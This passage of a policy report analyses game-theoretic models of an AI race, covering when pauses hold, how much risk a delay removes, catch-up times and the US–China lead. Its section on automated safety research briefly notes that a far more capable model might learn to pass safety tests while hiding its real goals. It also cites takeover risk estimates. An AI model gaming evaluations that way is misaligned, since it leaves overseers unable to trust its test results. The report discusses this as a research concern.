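The models give good reason to think that competition lowers safety, even among rivals who understand the danger and would all suffer from it. They offer much less evidence on whether one side should stop. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, everyone builds the technology and chooses only how carefully to build it. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that later work could let states stay out of the race or reach agreements. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, states can wait before deploying, but they can't agree to halt development.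 Roussel and colleagues replace the choice of safety level with a choice between pausing and racing.

Armstrong and colleagues also assume that a team can make its AI completely safe by giving up enough speed. All the danger in their model therefore comes from competition. If one of two teams left, the other would have no reason to cut corners and would build a perfectly safe AI. Yudkowsky and Soares would reject the assumption, because they think nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence at any speed. To test their view, a model would need to limit how safe anyone can be today and specify how quickly research raises that limit during a pause.

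## Models in which each side can pause

A developer or government can also decline to build a dangerous system, at least for a time. Several models include that choice, so they can help show when a pause would last and how total risk changes if only one side pauses.

### How dangerous AI must be for a joint pause to hold

In her 2022 article on slowing down AI, Grace describes three games in which two players each choose whether to build:

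- In the arms race, building weapons costs 1 unit. A player with more weapons than the other takes everything the other has, which is worth 10 units.
- In the suicide race, both players lose everything they have if either of them builds.
- In the safety-or-suicide race, building brings a 50 percent chance of that disaster. If the disaster doesn't happen, the rules of the arms race apply.

The table shows one player's payoffs under these rules.

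| Game | Neither builds | You build alone | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| Safety-or-suicide race | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

The arms race is a prisoner's dilemma, because building is better whatever the rival does. In the suicide race, it is better not to build even if the rival builds. The safety-or-suicide race is a stag hunt, because a side does better by holding back if its rival holds back (0 instead of −1) and by building if its rival builds (−6 instead of −10).

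The chance of doom determines which game the players are in. Building alone is worth 9 without doom and −11 with it, so its expected value is zero when the chance of doom is 45 percent. With Grace's other numbers unchanged, the game is a prisoner's dilemma below 45 percent and a stag hunt between 45 and 90 percent, and above 90 percent nobody should build.

Grace says she made these numbers up. The 45 percent threshold is high because her numbers make extinction only about as bad as winning is good. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, gives a more general rule. A side that breaks a joint pause wins if its AI is safe and causes doom if it isn't. If doom is k times as bad as winning is good, breaking the pause is worthwhile only when the chance of doom is below 1/(1 + k). The threshold is 50 percent if k is 1, 10 percent if k is 9, and 1 percent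 if k is 99.

The post's author considers nine conservative and notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. One commenter objected that winning could be as good as doom would be bad, at least to someone who wants their own values to shape the whole future. A leader who hopes superintelligence will keep them from dying of old age might also accept a high risk.

The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that a pause can't hold unless the risk is "well north of 50%". As quoted in the post, Ash thinks AI differs from nuclear weapons because a country that has held back can't retaliate once its rival has a working superintelligence. The author answers that this difference doesn't affect the risk threshold, because a side deciding whether to break a joint pause faces a rival that is also pausing.

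But Ash's point does affect how much trust a pause requires. Suppose doom has a 20 percent chance of happening and is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing to the rival is as bad as winning is good, a side should pause when it is at least 44 percent sure that the rival will too. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 71 percent. Sides that badly fear losing can therefore fail to start a pause that both would keep once it had begun.

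Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also begin with a prisoner's dilemma and end with a stag hunt. They first make the two changes described earlier, which lower the payoffs for racing, and then raise the payoff for joint restraint from 3 to 5.

| Version | Neither races | You race alone | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's final version | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

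They raise it because cooperation would reduce several dangers at once and might make war less likely. That reasoning assumes the cooperation works, so it gives rivals a reason to keep an agreement but is weaker evidence that they can reach one. Katzke and Futerman likewise call the situation a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that being first would bring domination, but they still give a side that holds back alone a payoff of 0. If losing is less bad than the racing view assumes, that payoff should be higher. If it is above 1, the payoff when both sides race, restraint is the better choice even against a rival that races.

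### How bad would it be if the rival won?

Carlsmith's example from the start of the report can show how fear of the rival changes the game. In it, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if your side builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if the rival does and 10 percent if neither rushes. This report adds values of 1 for a surviving world that your side leads, v for one that the rival leads and 0 for extinction. It also assumes that if both sides make the same choice, each is equally likely to end up leading.

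- If both hold back, the expected value is 0.9 × (1 + v)/2.
- If only your side rushes, it is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.
- If only the rival rushes, it is 0.4 × v.
- If both rush, it is 0.25 + 0.2 × v.

Rushing is still the best reply to a rushing rival, but the best reply to restraint depends on v.

| Value of a world the rival leads (v) | What each side prefers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above about 0.11 | To hold back if the rival does | Stag hunt |
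| From about −0.8 to 0.11 | To rush whatever the rival does, but with both holding back better than both rushing | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Below about −0.8 | To rush, even if the alternative is a joint pause | No agreement is worth making |

A negative v means that the rival's rule would be worse than extinction. For someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be exactly as bad as extinction, v is 0 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. That person should still want an enforceable pause, because a joint pause is worth 0.45 and a joint race only 0.25. Only someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be much worse than extinction has a case for rejecting every agreement.

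In this example, restraint by one side alone raises total risk. If both sides rush, the risk is 55 percent, halfway between 50 and 60 percent. If your side holds back and the rival doesn't, the risk rises to 60 percent.

The result changes if the rival might also hold back. Suppose the rival will certainly rush if you rush, but may hold back if you do. Each percentage point of chance that it follows your restraint lowers total risk by half a point, so restraint lowers total risk if that chance is above 10 percent. A side that also cares who leads should require a higher chance.

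| Value of a world the rival leads (v) | Restraint is worthwhile if the chance that the rival follows is above |
|---|---|
| 1 (you don't mind who leads) | 10% |
| 0.4 | 36% |
| 0 (as bad as extinction) | 56% |
| −0.5 | 82% |

So two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to pause first. If both think the rival is 25 percent likely to follow, pausing is the right choice for someone who cares only about total risk but the wrong one for someone with a v of 0.4.

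Each side may also overrate the safety of its own system. If both believe their own system carries a 50 percent risk and the other's 60 percent, at least one is wrong. If both systems actually carry a 55 percent risk, a pause by one side leaves total risk unchanged even if the rival doesn't pause.

### A leader and a follower

Most of these games treat the two sides as equals. Roussel and colleagues, in a May 2026 preprint that hasn't been through peer review, allow one state to be ahead. Each state either pauses or races, and one of them eventually builds superintelligence. If both make the same choice, the leader gets there first with probability

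1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ (delta) is the size of its lead and σ (sigma) determines how much luck matters. A state that races against a pausing rival gains 0.15 in capability, but if it wins, its system has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses and still wins builds a perfectly safe system.

In Roussel and colleagues' equations, σ measures how often the weaker side wins. They describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the equations one state always builds it. Emery-Xu and colleagues' measure of how decisive a race is acts as the reciprocal of σ, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10.

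A state's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 1 − W if its rival wins safely, and −C if there is a catastrophe. W, the winner's advantage, ranges from 0 to 1, and when W is 1 the loser gets nothing. C can be greater than 1, because losing control may be much worse than winning is good. A catastrophe harms both states, whichever one caused it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, contrasts this with a nuclear warhead, which mainly harms the enemy and endangers its owner through the enemy's response.

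Whether a state should pause depends on whether C is above a threshold. Let q be its chance of losing when both states make the same choice, and let B be 0.15/σ. The threshold is:

- W × q × (1 − exp(−B))/0.15 − 1 if the rival pauses
- 0.85 × W × q × (exp(B) − 1)/0.15 − 1 if the rival races

Applying both formulas to the leader and the follower gives the paper's four thresholds. Some intermediate lines in the paper's derivation contain misprints, but the final formulas follow from the payoffs. The table shows the results when W is 1 and σ is 0.1.

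| State | Pauses if the rival pauses, when C is above | Pauses even if the rival races, when C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, if they are level | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader, ahead by 0.2 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Follower, behind by 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The leader is much more willing to pause than the follower, because it may still win if it pauses. Roussel and colleagues use the thresholds to divide the possibilities into four "worlds".

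| World | Stable outcome | Example with W = 1 and σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | The states are level and C is 10 |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects | The states are level and C is 2 |
| Preemption | Both race | The states are level and C is 1 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | One state is ahead by 0.2 and C is 2 |

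In the Trust example, each state gets 0.50 if both pause and 0.45 if it races alone, so neither has a reason to break a joint pause. But a state that pauses alone gets −0.06, compared with about 0.13 if both race, so neither wants to pause unless the other does.

In the Subversion example, when the leader pauses, the follower can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing, which it considers worth the risk. The leader would still rather pause, because it wins safely 62 percent of the time.

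A joint pause is easier when luck matters more or the prize is smaller. If σ, the role of luck, is 0.2 instead of 0.1, the follower in the Subversion example no longer gains enough from racing, and both states pause. If the prize W falls from 1 to 0.7, two states that are level can keep a joint pause once C is above about 0.8 instead of 1.6.

The model also supports Aditya Sinha's claim that greater fear of a catastrophe, not a shortage of chips, ends the follower's sprint. If export controls widen the lead from 0.2 to 0.5, the follower becomes slightly less willing to stop, and its threshold rises from 3.6 to 4.1. But its chance of overtaking a pausing leader falls from 38 to 3 percent. As long as only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe, total risk then falls from 5.7 to 0.4 percent, even though the follower keeps sprinting.

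The 15 percent figure is a rough estimate. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. They also cite an older survey that put the risk of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. The model requires an estimate of how much more risk comes from racing than from pausing, and neither survey measured that.

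### When a lone pause lowers total risk

Roussel and colleagues ask what each state should do in its own interest, but their equations can also be used to calculate how a pause by one state alone changes total risk. The figures below are calculated from their model, again with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The last two columns show how dangerous or how unwelcome a rival would have to be before the pause became a mistake.

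| State that pauses alone | Total risk, before and after | Its chance of winning, before and after | Total risk rises if the rival's system is more dangerous by a factor of more than | Pause is worthwhile if the rival's dominance is less bad than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader, ahead by 0.2 | 15% → 5.7% | 88% → 62% | 3.4 | 43% of a catastrophe |
| Either state, if they are level | 15% → 12.3% | 50% → 18% | 1.6 | 10% of a catastrophe |
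| Follower, behind by 0.2 | 15% → 14.6% | 12% → 3% | 1.3 | 6% of a catastrophe |

If the two systems are equally dangerous, a pause by only one state always lowers total risk in this model, because the pausing state sometimes still wins and its system is then safe. A pause by the leader lowers total risk by more than 9 percentage points, while a pause by the follower barely lowers it.

The factors of 3.4, 1.6 and 1.3 apply when racing gives both states the same gain in speed but the rival's system is more dangerous than the pausing state's would have been. A pausing state removes the danger from every race it would have won, but it loses some of those wins to its rival. When two states are level, each wins half the time, and a state that pauses alone loses 63.5 percent of its wins. Total risk therefore falls as long as the rival's system is less than 1/0.635, or about 1.6, times as dangerous.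 A leader that pauses loses only 29 percent of its wins, so its pause lowers total risk even if the rival's system is three times as dangerous.

This rule also explains why Carlsmith's example gives the opposite result. A side in that example that holds back while the other rushes gives up its whole chance of being first. The factor is then 1/1, so restraint lowers total risk only if the rival's system is safer than the restrained side's. The rival's system is 1.2 times as dangerous, so total risk rises.

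The effect of a lone pause therefore depends heavily on whether it is a modest slowdown by a leader or a complete halt. A leader that slows down but keeps most of its chance of winning can lower total risk even when its rival is considerably more reckless. A developer that stops completely lowers total risk only if the halt has some other benefit, such as leading a rival to follow its example or use its safety research.

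The table's last column shows the effect of relative position when both systems carry the same risk and the rival's safe victory counts as a loss. If two states are level, a lone pause lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about 3 percentage points but raises the chance that the rival wins safely by 27 points. The pause is therefore worthwhile only if the rival's dominance would be less than about a tenth as bad as a catastrophe. A state in the lead can consider its rival's dominance much worse than that and still have good reason to pause.

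Applying the model to the United States and China requires estimates that nobody has, such as how likely each country's systems are to escape control. There is also no agreed way to convert a lead of 0.2 into months. In the model, that lead is a third larger than the advantage a state gains by dropping its precautions.

### What happens when the assumptions change

The assumption that pausing makes a system perfectly safe strongly favors restraint. Suppose a pause only halves the pausing state's risk, from 15 to 7.5 percent. When the states are level, a pause then raises total risk if the rival's system is more than 1.3 times as dangerous as the pausing state's would be without a pause. When the leader pauses, the threshold is 2.2 times. If a pause doesn't make the system any safer, it lowers total risk only when the rival's system is safer.

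Under the same assumption, when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, which is certain to be safe. The model's joint pause is therefore closer to an agreement to build slowly and carefully than to a moratorium.

The assumption that only the winner's system matters makes restraint look less effective. Roussel and colleagues note that the loser might still build its own system. If both systems count and each has an independent 15 percent chance of failing, two racing states face a total risk of 1 − 0.85 × 0.85, or about 28 percent. If one of them pauses and builds safely, total risk falls to 15 percent. When both systems count, a lone pause lowers total risk however dangerous the rival is, because the rival was going to build its system anyway.

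Adding more competitors weakens the effect of a lone pause. When the formula is extended to three equal developers, a pause by one of them lowers total risk from 15 to 13.5 percent, compared with 12.3 percent when there are two. The other developers share the wins that the pausing developer gives up, so the effect depends on the average danger of their systems. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (National Bureau of Economic Research), which models firms dividing limited resources between speed and safety, identifies a critical number of firms above which they race even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative.

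The states' beliefs may also differ, and a single skeptical government can draw a worried one into the race. Suppose the states are level and one of them doesn't believe in the danger at all, so its C is 0. It will race whatever its rival does. A rival with a C of 5 would keep a joint pause, but it will also race, because 5 is below the threshold of 8.9 for pausing alone.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control has been rising, which would make a joint pause more likely. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, opinion polls, and the government AI safety institutes that followed the Bletchley summit that year. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries, and much of it concerns how likely a disaster is, not how bad it would be. In the model, a higher probability can make a joint pause much easier to keep. If two level states thought racing carried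 a 30 percent risk instead of 15 percent, for the same gain in speed, they could keep a joint pause once C was above 0.3 instead of 1.6.

But public concern doesn't always change what governments do. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven concedes that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing. A reader of its essay objected that China isn't racing to superintelligence and mainly wants to spread cheap models through its economy. If so, the follower in the model doesn't describe China well.

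### Pausing when the other side can respond

Each state in Roussel and colleagues' model chooses only once. Real governments can watch what a rival does and change course, which can make restraint easier to sustain. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), analyzes both situations. Two countries choose between developing AI at a normal pace and accelerating. The country that reaches AGI first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, the added risk reduces both payoffs by c.

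When only one country accelerates, the other still gets there first with probability x, which is less than 0.5. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If that gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is a coordination game like the stag hunt.

For example, let A be 100, B be 40 and x be 0.3, so the gain from accelerating, before subtracting c, is 0.2 × 60 = 12. If c is 5, a country gets 77 by accelerating alone and 70 if both keep to the normal pace, so it accelerates. If c is 20, it gets 62 by accelerating alone, which is less than 70, so it has no reason to break a joint slowdown.

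But if its rival accelerates, a country always does better by accelerating too, no matter how large c is, because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. The model therefore assumes that one country's restraint can't reduce the danger, so its result isn't evidence that unilateral restraint fails in reality. Abraham and colleagues suggest that later work change this assumption. If a second accelerating country raised c by more than 12 for both countries, restraint would be the better choice even against a rival that accelerates.

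In the version with repeated choices, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn something from ordinary AI progress until it does. They agree to keep to the normal pace, and if either one accelerates, both accelerate from then on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in each round before AGI arrives, each country earns 3 if both keep to the agreement and 2 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 4. Let c be 5, so that the game would be a prisoner's dilemma if they chose only once.

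| Chance that AGI arrives in each round | Value of keeping the agreement | Value of breaking it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 86 | Restraint can last |
| 50% | 73 | 74 | Each country accelerates |

When AGI still seems far away, the threat of retaliation deters countries from breaking the agreement, because a country that breaks it can expect many rounds of lower earnings. When AGI is close, the race may end before retaliation does much harm. The example also depends on countries earning more before AGI arrives if they all slow down than if they all race. That isn't obvious, since faster development can bring useful products sooner.

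This conflicts with the advice to save a lead until systems are close to the dangerous level. A pause may lower risk most at that stage, but that is also when an agreement to pause is hardest to keep. Countries that want a joint pause at the dangerous stage may therefore need to agree to it earlier and strengthen enforcement as AGI approaches. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extends a series of race games to include dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and the spread of the technology, and finds that these dangers could change the incentives and create conditions for cooperation.

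A country can also retaliate only if it notices that the other has accelerated. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation is feasible only if the United States and China can share information and check each other's commitments. A country that could accelerate secretly for several rounds would benefit from breaking the agreement before its rival responded.

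## How much safety a delay buys and how long it can last

In the models above, the modeler assumes a figure for how much safer a pause makes an AI system, and nobody knows the real one. The length of the pause also matters, because a one-year pause is too short for safety research that takes ten years.

### What waiting costs

Waiting would have drawbacks even if every developer took part. Safe superintelligence might cure diseases and protect humanity from dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and each year of delay postpones those benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom weighs the harms and benefits for people alive now. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

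He first compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that safe superintelligence would keep their risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, so they could expect to live about 1,400 years. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is x, building it gives people (1 − x) × 1,400 years on average, which is more than 40 as long as x is below 97 percent. If safe superintelligence added only 20 years to their lives, x would have to be below 33 percent.

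In Bostrom's next model, developers can wait while safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk falls faster than people die. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by only 1 percent of its value each year, building immediately is the better choice in this model.

Carlsmith agrees that the speed of safety progress is crucial, but thinks Bostrom's death rate is much too high. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 percent of people die each year. The actual rate is 0.75 percent, or about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people. The figures differ because many people are still young, and their risk of dying will rise as they age. Carlsmith's figure is therefore more realistic for a delay of a few years, and Bostrom's for a delay of several decades.

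The table shows how long people now alive should wait if the risk starts at 20 percent. The middle column comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the last column uses the lower death rate in the same model.

| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Best wait if 2.5% of people die each year | Best wait if 0.75% of people die each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 8 months | About 11 years |
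| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

The death rate matters most when safety research makes moderate progress. The 11-year wait is somewhat too long because people alive now would die at a higher rate toward the end of it.

Bostrom leaves future generations out of this analysis, but Carlsmith gives them a lot of weight. For someone concerned mainly with humanity's survival, the downside of delay is the chance that something other than AI destroys civilization in the meantime, which Carlsmith puts at about 0.1 percent a year. A delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points a year. If the deaths of people now alive also count fully, the threshold is closer to 1 point a year. Carlsmith thinks safety research could quite easily reduce risk that quickly for years, though maybe not for decades.

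Some people consider a world without advanced AI much more dangerous. *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, puts the chance that such a world would end in death or severe decline within a century at more than 50 percent, or about 0.7 percent a year if spread evenly. But that estimate includes economic and political decline. Most of the dangers it covers would take generations to become critical, so they add little to the risk of a short pause.

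The people who decide when to deploy AI may also accept more risk than is good for everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more.

### When the benefit of waiting runs out

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up when AGI first becomes available, because researchers can then test the real system and use it in their work. He expects progress to slow again once they have made the easiest improvements. In one of his scenarios, AGI is available from the start, and the remaining risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for 3.6 months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for five years, and 2 percent after that. The table applies these rates to a starting risk of 20 percent.

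| Part of the pause | Risk at the end of it | How fast the risk falls |
|---|---|---|
| First 3.6 months | 13.9% | About 20 points a year |
| Next year | 10.5% | 3.5 points a year |
| Next five years | 8.1% | About 0.5 points a year |
| Later years | Keeps falling slowly | 0.16 points in the first year, then less |

Someone who wants the risk to fall by at least 0.75 points a year should end the pause after 1.3 years. That is also the best wait in Bostrom's own analysis of this scenario, which gives less weight to the distant future and allows for people's dislike of gambling with their lives. Someone who needs only 0.1 points a year should wait about 30 years, until the risk is down to 5 percent. Both would end the pause while considerable risk remained. Carlsmith criticizes supporters of restraint who demand something like formal proof of safety, because waiting for it could add more danger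 than it removes.

If these rates are right, even a short lead is valuable. A leader that spent one year on safety work would lower the risk from 20 to about 11 percent, while a six-year worldwide pause would lower it to about 8 percent. But Bostrom chose the rates to illustrate his argument. If the hardest safety problems take a decade to solve, a one-year pause would achieve much less.

The best wait is also shorter if the world becomes more dangerous during the pause, for example because existing AI makes it easier to create bioweapons. In Bostrom's scenario, doubling the death rate shortens the wait from 1.3 years to less than seven months.

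Safety tests can make a flexible pause better than one of fixed length, because developers can proceed after good results and keep waiting after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lowers the average risk at deployment from 15.1 to 11.5 percent but doubles the average wait to about three years, which is too long for a leader with only a few months to spare.

Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause before fully deploying it. If AGI would normally take five years and the risk starts at 20 percent, the best plan in his model is to build AGI immediately and pause for 1.3 years, which would mean deploying it 3.7 years earlier than normal. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom criticizes Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent.

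The plan works only if developers can pause at the end. If rivals are too close for anyone to stop, the risk is 20 percent instead of the 10.5 percent expected with a pause. Without the rush, five years of ordinary safety work would have lowered the risk to about 15 percent, even with no pause afterward. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leader to use its own lead to pause, since this requires no new regulator and the pause ends naturally when a rival catches up.

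*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* also favors saving a limited delay for late in development. It recommends accepting some risk of losing control earlier so there is more time to make it safe to hand work over to AI systems.

### Estimates of what a lead is worth

Nobody has measured how much a longer lead reduces the risk, so the available figures are personal judgments. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover at 7 percent if countries cooperate closely and allow about ten years for safety work. He puts it at 75 percent if developers make almost no effort on safety.

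In 2026 he judged that even if Anthropic had a three-month lead, the chance of a takeover would be around 20 percent. He thought a lead of two or three years would substantially lower the risk if the company used it well for safety, but he considered such a lead unlikely.

If the difference between Greenblatt's 20 percent and 7 percent were due only to time, the risk would fall by an average of about 1.3 percentage points a year. This exceeds even the stricter of Carlsmith's thresholds. But the two situations differ in other ways, since close cooperation between countries would also reduce the pressure to cut corners. The 75 percent estimate suggests Greenblatt thinks developers' safety effort matters at least as much as the length of their lead.

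### Do safety researchers need the newest models?

In the 2023 debate, Nora Belrose argued against a pause partly because safety researchers need advanced models for their experiments. She thought that theoretical work done before such models existed had led the field into dead ends. Another participant, Daniel Filan, replied that some of that work had been right.

Belrose's objection is much stronger against an early pause than a late one, because researchers can still study a powerful model if developers stop after building it. The rules of the pause also matter, because safety research would slow down if each project needed government approval, as Belrose feared.

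Advanced models can now also do some safety research. In *A3* (March 2026), Zhang, Sleight and Benton presented an AI agent that corrects safety failures in other models with little human help. One of these failures is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic asked whether such systems could help safety research keep up with AI development. It found that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

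*Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, published by Anthropic in August, describes a broader test in which the company's Claude model looked for ways to correct ten kinds of failure. For all ten, Claude found methods that improved safety test scores without making the corrected models less capable. The methods also worked on tests that Anthropic had held back, and on models more than four times as large. On deception, Claude closed 85 percent of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, compared with 20 percent for human researchers. Claude may have done better partly because it could try many ideas and revise them after each test.

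If AI systems can do safety research on more serious problems, each month of delay would allow much more of it. A pause in training would also free computing power to run these automated researchers. But a pause that began before the systems were good enough at this research would lose some of that benefit. Carlsmith adds that any rules for a pause would have to let researchers use capable models and enough computing power.

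These results are weaker evidence about loss of control. Anthropic studied failures that researchers can already score, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks, so an automated researcher can tell whether a method works. A far more capable model might learn to pass the tests while hiding its real goals. The automated researchers also need to be trustworthy. In another study, Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

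People who don't trust automated safety research need a much longer pause. Yudkowsky and Soares would use the time to make human researchers more intelligent, which Carlsmith expects to take more than a decade if it relies on changes to the biological brain.

### Would progress jump after a pause?

An overhang could cancel part of a delay by causing a sudden jump in capability after the pause. That jump would also give people less chance to find problems in slightly stronger systems before facing much stronger ones.

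In the earlier example of a two-year ban, computing power keeps doubling every year, so the first training run afterward can be four times as large as the last one before the ban. That is as large as it would have been by then without a ban. On these assumptions, the overhang cancels the delay in computing power but doesn't make AI arrive earlier than it otherwise would. Researchers gain two years to study existing models but lose two years of experience with the models that companies would have built during the ban.

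A long pause would probably slow chip production too, because demand from AI companies drives much of the investment in it. If computing power grew only half as fast during the ban, it would double once in the two years instead of twice. When the ban ended, developers would jump to twice the computing power they used before it, which would still leave them a year behind the old trend.

Other technologies provide little evidence of jumps in progress after a pause. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, a forum post, concludes that there are none, although land speed records come up in the discussion as a partial case. This is only somewhat reassuring, because few technologies have stopped advancing while the equipment needed to build them kept improving.

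Governments could also reduce the jump by raising the limit on training runs in steps. Belrose doubts they would manage this after a partial pause, because political pressure to lift the limit would grow as countries outside the pause caught up.

An overhang is less of a problem for relative position. A leader that keeps buying chips while it pauses can use them afterward to regain some of its lead. This sudden progress makes the pause less useful for safety, but it also means the leader loses less ground by pausing.

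### How long before someone else catches up

A pause that limits computing power can't stop developers elsewhere from finding better algorithms. Carlsmith uses a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

Suppose a holdout has 10 percent of the leader's computing power and knows the same methods. To match the paused leader, it needs about 3.3 halvings of the computing power required, which at 8 months each take just over two years. With 1 percent of the leader's computing power, it needs about 6.6 halvings, or roughly four and a half years. At the ends of the confidence interval for the halving time, the holdout with 10 percent would catch up in about 17 months or nearly four years.

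In December 2025 the research organization Epoch AI estimated that algorithms were improving much faster, about sixfold a year, although that figure is very uncertain. At that rate, a holdout with 10 percent of the computing power would catch up in about 15 months.

A pause could also slow the search for better algorithms. Carlsmith expects this if the pause greatly reduces AI research and the computing power available for experiments. But he warns that AI systems could speed up the search by doing more of the research themselves. The table shows how much difference it would make if algorithms improved half as fast during the pause.

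| Rate of algorithmic progress | Holdout with 10% of the computing power catches up in | Holdout with 1% catches up in |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' rate | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| Half that rate | 4.4 years | 8.9 years |
| Epoch AI's rate | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| Half that rate | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |

These times assume that the holdout's computing power stays the same. If it doubled every year, the 2.2 years in the first row would fall to 1.3. But a holdout that didn't know the leader's best methods would need extra time to discover or steal them.

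Better algorithms also weaken limits on the size of training runs. If algorithms improve at Ho and colleagues' rate, governments would have to cut the permitted size by about 65 percent every year to hold capability steady. After five years the limit would be less than 1 percent of the original, or close to 0.01 percent at Epoch AI's rate. Carlsmith suggests tightening the limits over time, but improving algorithms are one reason he doubts a halt could last for decades.

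The catch-up times in the table apply best to a broad coalition with a few weak holdouts. A single company that pauses usually faces competitors with far more than a tenth of its computing power. If a competitor has half as much and knows the same methods, it catches up in 8 months at Ho and colleagues' rate, or in less than 5 months at Epoch AI's.

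## How large the lead is and what winning would give

How much the United States would lose by pausing depends on how far ahead it is. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines the results of many tests, American developers have built every leading model since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Other estimates in months are similar. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports Epoch's late November estimate of six to seven months. Ahmed thinks the gap could reach nine months if Chinese companies find it harder to rent chips and copy American models.

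### Why measurements of the lead disagree

Comparisons of test scores make the lead look much smaller. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a gap of 2.7 percent. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, after an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that it had fallen to about 3 percent by October.

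A gap of a few percent in score can amount to months. Epoch gives Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, a score of 145.3, about 3 percent below the 150 of OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 146.8 in April, so Qwen3-Max was about five months behind. That estimate is uncertain, because Epoch's margin of error for Qwen3-Max includes GPT-5's score.

The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. If Epoch added 100 points to every score, the gap in points would stay the same, but the percentage would fall below 2 percent.

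The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro looked only two months behind the best American models. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, and some were not public, so developers could not prepare for those. Easy tests hide the gap because every good model scores near the top. DeepSeek's model got 97 percent on one mathematics test and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 100. On a private test that involved rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model got 44 percent and GPT-5.5 got 78.

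The gap also narrows whenever a Chinese company releases a strong model, and widens again with the next American one. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the lead gone after Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 beat the newest American models at one kind of coding. A week later, the British and American governments published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In tests on 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, while the best models achieved it on an average of 20 flaws.

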